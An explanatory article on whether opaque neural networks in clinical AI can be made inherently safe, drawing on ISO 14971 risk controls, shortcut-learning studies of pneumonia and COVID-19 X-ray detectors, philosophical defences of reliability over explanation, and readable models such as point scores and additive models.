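# Opaque machine learning models and the feasibility of inherently safe clinical AI

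## Clinical AI, opacity and inherently safe design

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to inform or make decisions about patients' diagnosis, risk or treatment. Many of these systems rely on neural networks, a family of models that developers fit to examples instead of programming with explicit rules. Neural networks can be very accurate, but they are opaque, meaning that experts who inspect one cannot say why it gives a particular output. To make products safe, engineers usually prefer inherently safe design, which removes a hazard, to guards, alarms or warnings, which only control it. Removing a hazard normally requires finding it first, and researchers dispute whether anyone can find the hazards in an opaque model.

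### Four kinds of clinical AI

An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a label or a probability, such as a 0.87 probability that the lesion is malignant. A risk score takes entries from the health record (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and returns the probability of an event, such as death from pneumonia. A dosing recommender takes the patient's current state and returns a treatment, such as a number of units of insulin. Each dose changes the patient's state, which is the next input. A language-model assistant takes text and returns text. Clinicians and patients use them to answer questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses.

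The assistant differs from the rest because it can produce any sentence at all, and often no single sentence is the correct one. A classifier or a risk score has a narrow range of possible outputs, and a biopsy or the passage of time can show whether it was right. A dosing recommender falls somewhere in between, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published guidance on the risks of machine-learning devices that excludes large language models and generative AI (ISO, 2026). According to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (NSF, 2026), a commentary from a testing and certification organisation, the guidance assumes models with bounded outputs and a definable ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check each output against.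 NSF also considers the limits of the exclusion unclear, because a manufacturer can constrain a language model to choose among a few labels and must then decide for itself whether the guidance covers the device.

### How a neural network works

The building block of a neural network is a unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common version is

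$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. A single unit is no harder to understand than an income tax with a threshold. Units sit in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one gives the prediction. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

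Before training, the parameters are mostly random numbers. Developers collect $m$ past cases, each with an input $x_i$ (an X-ray, say) and a label $y_i$ (the diagnosis a radiologist gave). A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's prediction $h(x_i)$ lies from the label. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}.$$

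Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk, but "average error" is a safer name in medicine, where "risk" has another meaning. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on a small batch of cases. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with further batches many thousands of times. Developers then measure performance on test data kept out of training, because a network can fit its training cases too closely and fail on new ones. Language models are first trained in much the same way, with a passage of text as the input and the next fragment of text as the label. Further training then shapes how they respond to requests.

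No one writes down a medical rule at any point. Training keeps a pattern if it lowers the average error, whether that pattern is the outline of a tumour or a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. For example, one hospital's markings on its X-ray films would be a shortcut if that hospital treated sicker patients.

No one can simply read a trained model's rules from its weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and connecting all of them to one layer of 1,000 units takes about 150 million weights. Practical image networks use fewer by reusing weights across the picture, but they commonly still have millions, and large language models have billions. Anyone with access to the file can print all these weights, but no single weight stands for "irregular border", and each weight's effect depends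 on the others. The list of weights is also arbitrary, because reordering ten units within a layer, along with their connections, gives more than 3.6 million different lists that all describe the same function.

A model's opacity depends mainly on its size. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is easy to follow with five branches but impossible to follow with a million. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) places the threshold for opacity at the limits of human short-term memory. It also classes random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as black boxes.

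### What opacity is

Opacity here means that experts with every parameter, all the code and the full training set still could not say, on inspection, why a network scored one lesion as malignant and another as benign. In the final draft of its machine-learning guidance, ISO (2026) refers to an "inherent opacity" that causes difficulty even for well-trained clinicians. People also often call a model opaque when its owner keeps it secret, as a company can do with a ten-line formula, or when the reader lacks training, as when a clinician who never studied statistics meets a regression equation. Publication would solve the first problem, and a course or a helpful colleague would solve the second, but neither would explain the network's scores.

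ISO also separates transparency from explainability. Transparency means the relevant people get appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources, performance and limitations. Explainability means the system can present the important factors behind its results in a way humans understand. A manufacturer can therefore be fully transparent about a model whose results it cannot explain.

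Hatherley and colleagues describe two forms of opacity, inference opacity and training opacity. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. Training opacity is common because the parameters are sensitive to tiny changes in the data and even to the order of the cases. Either form can occur without the other. For example, a diagnostic model could consist of a million simple frequencies, each recording how often patients with some disease had some symptom. Anyone could recompute each frequency from the records, so the model would have no training opacity. It would still have inference opacity, because a person could not follow a prediction that weighs thousands of frequencies at once.

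Inference opacity is the more direct safety problem because it prevents people from predicting what the model will do with the next patient. Training opacity makes faults harder to repair. A developer who finds one may be unable to tell which training cases caused it, and retraining yields a different network that may have different faults.

### Hazard, risk and the order of preference

ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), already gives device makers a vocabulary for this kind of problem. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to one. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put control measures in place.

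If a dosing recommender suggests ten times too much insulin, the wrong recommendation is the hazard, the hazardous situation begins when a nurse is about to act on it, and the harm is the injury from low blood sugar. The risk depends on how often this whole sequence occurs and how severe the injury is. ISO requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level, and it assumes that some residual risk remains. Calling a system "inherently safe" is therefore a claim about particular hazards and does not mean that the system has no risk.

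ISO 14971 puts the ways of controlling risk in an order of preference, which BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body, illustrates with physical examples:

- Inherently safe design comes first. If a device has no sharp edges, nobody can cut themselves on one.
- Protective measures come next, for hazards that the manufacturer cannot design out. A lead apron shields its wearer from radiation that is still there, and an alarm calls staff to a danger that already exists.
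- Information for safety comes last, and includes high-voltage warnings, instructions and user training.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's law on medical devices, sets the same order of priority. After applying controls, the manufacturer estimates the residual risk and checks that the controls have not introduced new risks. If the risk is still unacceptable and further control is impracticable, BSI says the manufacturer can show that the benefits outweigh the risk, restrict the device's intended use, change the device, or abandon it.

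Hospital tubing shows why safe design comes before labels and training. A patient in intensive care may need dozens of devices at once, and many of their tubes used to end in similar connectors, so a tired nurse could attach one to the wrong system and send a substance into the wrong part of the body. Manufacturers and hospitals tried colour-coding, labels, tags and training. According to *Medical Device Connectors*, a page from the US device regulator, FDA, these did not solve the problem because people applied them inconsistently and none of them physically prevented a wrong connection. International standards then introduced incompatible connectors for unrelated high-risk systems, which FDA says staff cannot link by accident or force to fit. It helped a great deal that anyone could see the cause of the hazard, which was that the connectors matched.

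### Risk, uncertainty and average error

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The standard example of inherently safe design is leaving hydrogen out of an airship, which excludes the hazard. Keeping the hydrogen and adding apparatus to stop it igniting only controls the hazard, because the hydrogen can still burn if the apparatus fails.

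These strategies aim at more than a low estimated risk. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk has known odds, as in roulette, whereas epistemic uncertainty means that the odds are unknown or only partly known because we lack knowledge that could in principle be obtained. Engineers have a practical reason to keep the two apart, although some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a ship with so low a calculated chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost over 1,000 million dollars per expected life saved. He argues that a good engineer would still fit them, because the calculation may be wrong.

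Minimising average error deals with risk, at least when the training cases resemble future patients, but not with epistemic uncertainty. The formula above averages only over the cases in the training set. If the hospital that uses the model treats a different population (a distribution shift), the average may be a poor guide, and the developer may have no way to know how poor. Even in the right population, some combinations of age, disease and medication are so rare that the data contain no examples. The network still returns an output for these patients, but it reflects the assumptions built into the model more than any evidence.

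Averages can also hide concentrated failures. If a test set of 10,000 patients includes 50 with an unusual condition and the model is wrong about all 50, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. Varshney (2016) argues in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that when clinicians will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average. The loss function usually measures a distance between numbers, so a missed cancer may count for no more than a false alarm unless the developer weights the errors differently.

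### The four strategies in machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh look for a machine-learning counterpart to each strategy, mainly as a way of reducing epistemic uncertainty.

| Strategy | Physical example | Machine-learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Airship without hydrogen | Interpretable models; inputs with a causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Bridge that bears twice its maximum expected load | Training for the worst plausible conditions; limits on how much worse one group may fare |
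| Safe fail | Electrical fuse, boiler safety valve | Reject option: no prediction, and a person takes the case |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide and warn users; open code and data |

Varshney and Alemzadeh's argument for inherently safe design starts from quirks in training data. A complex model may achieve high accuracy by relying on these quirks, then fail when the data change. If people can understand the model, they can find the quirks and remove them. Alternatively, the developer can use only inputs that are causally related to the outcome. This second remedy suits a risk score based on clinical variables such as blood pressure. It is much harder to apply to an image classifier, because it makes little sense to ask whether a particular pixel causes a disease. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that both remedies may reduce accuracy somewhat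 on standard tests.

The idea of a safety reserve translates into mathematics. Let $\theta$ stand for something the developer does not know, such as the share of future patients who have the disease. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected error of model $h$ under that condition, and $R^*(\theta)$ the error of the best model for it. The developer then chooses $h$ to keep

$$\max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

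small, which limits the worst shortfall instead of the average one. Like extra steel in a bridge, this protects against harsher conditions than anyone expects, though only within the range of $\theta$ that the developer thought to include.

The other counterparts also have gaps. Software with a reject option typically withholds a prediction when a case lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this boundary's position is largely guesswork where training cases are scarce, so they would always send patients with rare combinations of features to a person. Publishing the code, a procedural safeguard, is not enough by itself, because a trained model's behaviour depends as much on the data as on the software.

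### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model has an actual decision rule that a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up a few points. A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output afterwards, by approximating the model. Saliency maps, for example, colour the regions of an image that most influenced the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) highlights influential features in images or text and works with any type of model. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each input feature a share of the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

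Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept post hoc explanations as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. A less faithful explanation can miss the shortcut that harms a patient. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

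Their own defence of these methods is that they are useful. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had saliency maps than when they had the black box alone. They add that human experts also often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that medicine relies on them anyway. This is a fair argument for giving clinicians explanations, at least for tasks where trials show a benefit, but it does not answer Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection. A saliency map may help a radiologist catch an error, but it is an external control because the rule that produced the error stays in the model.

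## Whether opacity rules out built-in safety

If nobody can find the hazards in a neural network, it may seem that nobody can make one safe by design. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inherently safe design removes hazards instead of controlling them.
2. Designers can remove only the hazards they can identify.
3. A trained network's hazards lie in the function it has learned.
4. Opacity hides that function from the designers.
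5. So nobody can make a trained network inherently safe.

Much of the reasoning on this question comes from Varshney and Alemzadeh's argument for interpretable models. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) judged that self-driving cars were far from having inherently safe AI and worked on other strategies.

The argument holds for one important kind of hazard, an error in the learned function that nobody has thought to look for. It does not hold for every hazard, and a readable model would also make some of the errors attributed to opacity.

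### What designers need to know about a hazard

The first premise only restates the definition of inherently safe design. The premise that designers must identify a hazard before removing it goes beyond that definition, and the hospital tubing case supports it because the hazard there was easy to see.

Software engineers usually look for hazards by checking the code against a specification, a document that states what the program must do. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, explain that this is generally not feasible for a trained model, because it learns its rules from examples. Those rules may differ from what the designers wanted, and reviewers have no text they can read to find the difference. They also cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the software safety methods used in the car industry do not apply to machine-learning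 models.

However, designers can sometimes remove a hazard without knowing how it would lead to harm. Someone who knows that an airship fire depends on hydrogen can prevent it by removing the hydrogen, without predicting where a spark might come from. So the premise holds only in a weaker form. Designers must be able to name the harm and something it depends on, but they need not trace every path to it.

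### How a network learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning most clearly illustrates the premise that a network's hazards lie in its learned function. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict pneumonia using 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 300 patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 20 do. Technicians at the two hospitals place different metal markers in the corner of the image.

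A network that ignored the images would do best by giving every patient a probability of 16%, the overall rate. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and this network's average loss would be 0.44. A network that detected only the markers could give 30% to every patient at hospital A and 2% to every patient at hospital B, which lowers the average loss to 0.35. Training therefore rewards marker detection. It also rewards detecting real signs of pneumonia, but those are faint and vary between patients, while a marker looks much the same every time. The finished network may use both, and nobody sets how much it relies on each.

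In the extreme case, a model would learn only to tell the two hospitals apart. It would predict pneumonia for everyone at hospital A and for no one at hospital B.

| | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (model answers "pneumonia") | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B (model answers "no pneumonia") | 20 | 980 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of pneumonia patients it flags, is 300 out of 320, or 94%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it clears, is 980 out of 1,680, or 58%. A third common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Here the pneumonia patient scores higher in 54.7% of pairs and ties in 42.7%, so

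$$\text{AUC} = 0.547 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.427) = 0.76.$$

Although these figures suggest a mediocre but working pneumonia detector, the model gives every patient within a hospital the same score, so its AUC at each hospital is 0.5. It wrongly flags all 700 healthy patients at A and misses all 20 pneumonia cases at B. Testing on held-out images from the pooled data would not reveal this, because those images carry the same markers.

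### Pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data.

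A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images pooled from the same hospitals. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The pooled test greatly overstated the network's skill, although the network still did somewhat better in Indiana than networks trained on just one of the two sources, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

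To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
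| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but every unbalanced version did worse than the balanced one on the Indiana images. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. The pattern is still good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the design held the overall pneumonia rate and the number of patients constant.

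A more extreme case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way, using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 NIH images. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

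DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see which features the networks relied on. When they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the COVID-19 collection tended to be positioned that way. The networks probably also used some real signs of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to those signs.

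### How much opacity hides

In both studies, researchers found serious faults in opaque networks by changing the training data or the images and measuring the effect on the output. They did this without reading the weights, of which the pneumonia network has about seven million. The premise that opacity hides the learned function is therefore too strong.

But experiments like these usually test one suspicion at a time, and people can overlook problems. Zech and colleagues trained a network that separated Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images with 100% accuracy. They realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The departments also had different pneumonia rates (32.8% and 41.1%), so even a model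 built for this one hospital could have learned to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

Other shortcuts are even harder to notice. *Mask of truth* (2024) describes tests in which researchers covered parts of medical images to see whether networks relied on irrelevant regions. Performance figures gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the paper warns that the same kind of analysis showed no sign of them in glaucoma detection. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans use the patient's sex and race even when people cannot see the cues for them in the scan.

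Testing a model at another hospital helps, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a model that relied on either could pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A network may learn to detect the drain, and since hospitals everywhere use drains, it may do well in tests at any of them. It would then miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived at an emergency department and have no drain yet.

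Designers of an opaque model can therefore find particular faults but cannot show that they have found them all. This is enough to support the argument's conclusion for hazards within the learned function.

### Tests of newer models

Developers now often start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, and adapt them to a specific task. In tests from 2026, these models had the same fault in some cases but not all.

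In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays together with medical text. They froze its image network and trained 17 simple classifiers, attached at successive depths, to detect disease. An earlier network they cite had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. With MedCLIP the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. Pedersen and colleagues still see signs of a shortcut, because the classifiers' confidence in the deeper layers differed somewhat between images with and without drains. This is fairly weak evidence, since confidence differed mainly between patients with and without the disease.

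Pedersen and colleagues' results for an enlarged heart are more encouraging. They compared images from two makes of scanner at a Spanish hospital and found no sign that MedCLIP's classifiers used the scanner as a shortcut. This is probably because about 9% of patients in the training data had the condition on either scanner, so recognising the scanner would not have helped. Pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on one scanner as on the other, and for that condition they did find a pattern consistent with a shortcut. But the test set contained only four pneumothorax cases from one of the scanners, so this is weak evidence. The image labels were also unreliable. Of five images that the researchers checked by eye, three labelled as showing no drain did show one.

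Models that produce text about images can fail in a related way. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed the lesion from an image and found that the model's answers persisted. A model that still reports an erased lesion must be basing its answer on something else, such as the rest of the image or the wording of the question.

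For brain scans, *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) links foundation models' failures on unfamiliar datasets to how they encode images from each dataset. However, a trace of the hospital inside a model is not necessarily a shortcut. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the hospital can be recovered from a brain-scan network before any pretraining. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the general point that a model may contain information about the scanner or hospital that doesn't affect its diagnoses. To demonstrate a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected cue, or its link with the disease, and show that the predictions change too.

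### Removing a hazard without reading the network

Designers can often remove a hazard from a clinical system without making its network less opaque, because the network is only one part of the system a patient is exposed to. For example, a dosing recommender might suggest ten times too much insulin. If the software only displays its suggestion and has no connection to the insulin pump, a person must see the dose before the pump can deliver it. This is true whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to inspect the network to confirm it.

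This differs from adding a filter that blocks large doses, which leaves the network in control of the pump and must work every time. A missing connection cannot fail. Fixed limits on outputs can resemble either, depending on how engineers build them.

Designers can also remove a hazard by changing the network's inputs. If they crop the corners from every X-ray, the network cannot use a metal marker that appears only there. But it may still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image and use that as a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

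Changing the training data is a more thorough remedy. When both hospitals in the training set had a 5% pneumonia rate, recognising the hospital gave the network no advantage, and its AUC was almost the same at those hospitals as in Indiana (0.739 and 0.732). The network was just as opaque as the others. Careful data collection can have a similar effect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which chest X-rays came from COVID-19 patients in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. The researchers found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

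Shortcuts are harder to remove after training has begun. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. Zhang added a component that suppressed information about the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Some of the hospital signal remained, and the review cautions that other irrelevant information may remain too. Suppressing such information can also do harm, because a hospital's equipment and procedures are sometimes correlated with real differences in how ill its patients are.

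A weaker hospital signal also does not always make a model work better elsewhere. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), training on unlabelled images from several hospitals raised the AUC at a new hospital by about 0.095, but suppressing the hospital signal did not guarantee a gain. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) reports that, in fair comparisons, methods designed to help models work in new settings rarely beat ordinary training. None of these methods can fix the problem in data like the early COVID-19 collections, where the source and the disease matched perfectly, so a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also ignore the disease.

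These examples show why a claim of inherent safety always needs a named hazard. Incompatible connectors stop a nurse from attaching a feeding tube to a vein, but the nurse can still give the wrong drug through the right tube. Similarly, a dosing recommender with no connection to the pump is inherently safe against delivering doses that no one has seen, but a tired nurse can still copy a bad suggestion.

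Disconnecting the pump made the system safe in one respect without making the network itself safer, but balancing the data changed what the network learned. In either case, device makers have to control the risks of the whole device. A more serious limitation is that designers cannot remove a model's ability to cause harm when its usefulness depends on the same ability. A diagnostic model must be able to classify patients as healthy, so it can also classify a sick patient as healthy.

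### Errors that readability would not remove

Transparent models also produce wrong diagnoses. Suppose a risk score uses five items that a doctor can add up by hand, and 100 patients have identical entries for all five. If 10 of these patients will die, some errors are unavoidable because all 100 receive the same result. A low-risk result would be wrong for 10 of them, and a high-risk result would be wrong for 90. The errors come from information missing from the score. More inputs might separate some of these patients, but doctors never know everything that affects a patient's outcome. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues accordingly treat a residual error rate as typical of statistical learning in general.

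Readable models can also learn shortcuts. The rule in the worked example, "hospital A means pneumonia", is easy to read. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models on the COVID-19 data, including a logistic regression, and these lost just as much performance at new hospitals. Their regression used 1,024 features from a neural network, so it was hardly readable, but the result suggests that simplicity alone gives little protection against bad data.

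Readability makes it possible to notice when a model has learned a faulty rule. Any doctor who saw the rule "hospital A means pneumonia" would reject it, and researchers who read a pneumonia risk model found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Opacity therefore makes some avoidable errors much harder to find, but it does not create the errors that come with prediction. If inherent safety required never misclassifying a patient, no readable model would achieve it either.

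### Reliability in place of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London accepts that many medical AI systems are opaque but denies that this is a good reason to avoid them. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure how it works. They also rely on the judgement of experienced colleagues who cannot fully explain how they reached it. London thinks doctors understand the body too poorly to insist on explanations, and that careful tests of whether something works matter more.

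Explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong, but by then many women had had needlessly extensive surgery.

London also argues that choosing a less accurate model can harm patients. If an opaque model would find 9,500 of 10,000 cancers and a readable one 9,300, a hospital that insisted on the readable model would miss 200 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that other benefits make up for such losses. He would still restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

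Juan Durán, a philosopher, and Karin Jongsma, a bioethicist, developed a related defence in 2021 under the name computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For instance, most people are justified in believing a thermometer's reading, although few could explain how the thermometer works. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing an opaque model's result if there is good evidence that the model is reliable. Such evidence includes formal checks and validation, tests of how the results hold up under changed assumptions, expert knowledge, and a record of past successes and failures. They add that even when this belief is justified, doctors must still decide whether acting on the result is right for the patient.

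Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, extends the reliabilist approach to cover degrees of confidence and change over time. He separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. A doctor's confidence in the system is justified if it comes from a way of assessing the system that usually makes perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. This standard is hard to meet in a busy ward, because a doctor cannot run thousands of tests before each decision. Ferrario suggests that users may have to rely on certification by auditors and regulators.

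Reliability is different from inherent safety, because a model that rarely fails still has the hazard. London, Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can responsibly use an opaque network despite the hazard, as doctors do with drugs that have known side effects. Their arguments therefore do not refute the claim that such a network cannot be inherently safe.

Their position also depends on testing the model on the right cases. The pneumonia network with an AUC of 0.931 looked reliable when tested on pooled data from two hospitals, but much less so when tested on each hospital separately. A pneumothorax model that detects chest drains might look reliable across dozens of hospitals and still miss the condition in new emergency patients, who don't yet have drains. Testers who don't understand the model may not know which groups of patients to check.

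### Replies on interpretability and on the comparison with drugs

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits and do not want to ban them. They argue that London's examples show only that opacity can be acceptable in medicine. A readable model may still be better when one is available.

Their main objection is that an accurate model does not necessarily improve patients' health. A diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it appropriately, and people often respond badly to algorithms. Experts may reject a system's good advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, especially if the system seems opaque to them. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore produce better results than a more accurate one that they ignore. In the earlier example, doctors would find 9,300 cancers if they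 followed the readable model in every case. If they followed the opaque model in only nine cases out of ten, and missed the cancers in the remaining cases, they would find 8,550 instead of 9,500.

This shows that the more accurate model may not be the better choice, but not how often that happens. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that it will often be uncertain in advance which kind of model would help patients more. Trials that measure patients' health could settle the question for a particular pair of models. London also calls for such trials, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

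They also question whether accuracy and readability conflict, citing Cynthia Rudin's argument that readable models are often as accurate as neural networks on structured data such as health records. Where Rudin is right, London's objection does not hold, because choosing the readable model leads to no additional deaths.

Another objection to the comparison with aspirin and lithium is that a network's output can depend on which company made the scanner and how the hospital stores its records, as the chest X-ray studies showed. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and its effect does not depend on either. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes shortcuts that arise even from smaller differences, those between two individual imaging devices. It warns that a single device could cause similar problems as its sensor ages or after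 a software update, especially if researchers scan the healthy and ill patients at different times.

London could answer that drugs don't work identically everywhere either. Age, other illnesses and other medicines alter a drug's effect, and patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. But doctors know to consider these differences between patients when they prescribe. A model is exposed to the same differences and also to changes in equipment, image processing and record-keeping, which doctors may never hear about. Ferrario similarly argues that a system's actual trustworthiness declines as its surroundings change, even if nobody alters the system.

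The comparison with drugs therefore supports using opaque models after good testing, but the test results apply to a particular combination of model, equipment, records and patients. A hospital that replaces its scanners may need to test the model again, although it would have no reason to repeat the trials of lithium.

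## Models that people can read

The most direct way to build safety into clinical AI is to use a model whose rule people can read. Reviewers can then check the rule and change the parts that look dangerous before doctors use it. For tables of clinical measurements, choosing a readable model usually reduces accuracy only a little. Readable models are harder to build for images, and nobody has one that can hold a conversation.

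### Point scores

The simplest readable models are point scores. Doctors use one called CURB-65 to judge how ill a pneumonia patient is. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing (at least 30 breaths a minute), low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. In the 2003 study that introduced the score, about 1.5% of patients with zero or one point died, compared with about 22% of those with three or more. A doctor can work out the score at the bedside and can also see what it leaves out, such as whether the patient has cancer.

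A short list of inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms that have only five entries.

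The main weakness of point scores is their thresholds. CURB-65 gives patients aged 65 and 95 the same single point for age but gives a 64-year-old none, although the risk at 64 is nearly the same as at 65.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model uses a curve for each input instead of points. Its prediction is a sum:

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

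Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of an outcome such as death, and $g$ converts that probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $b_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_i(x_i)$ is the height of the curve for input $i$ at the patient's value. $P$ is a selected list of input pairs, such as age and cancer, whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Reviewers can view each $f_i$ as a line graph and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map.

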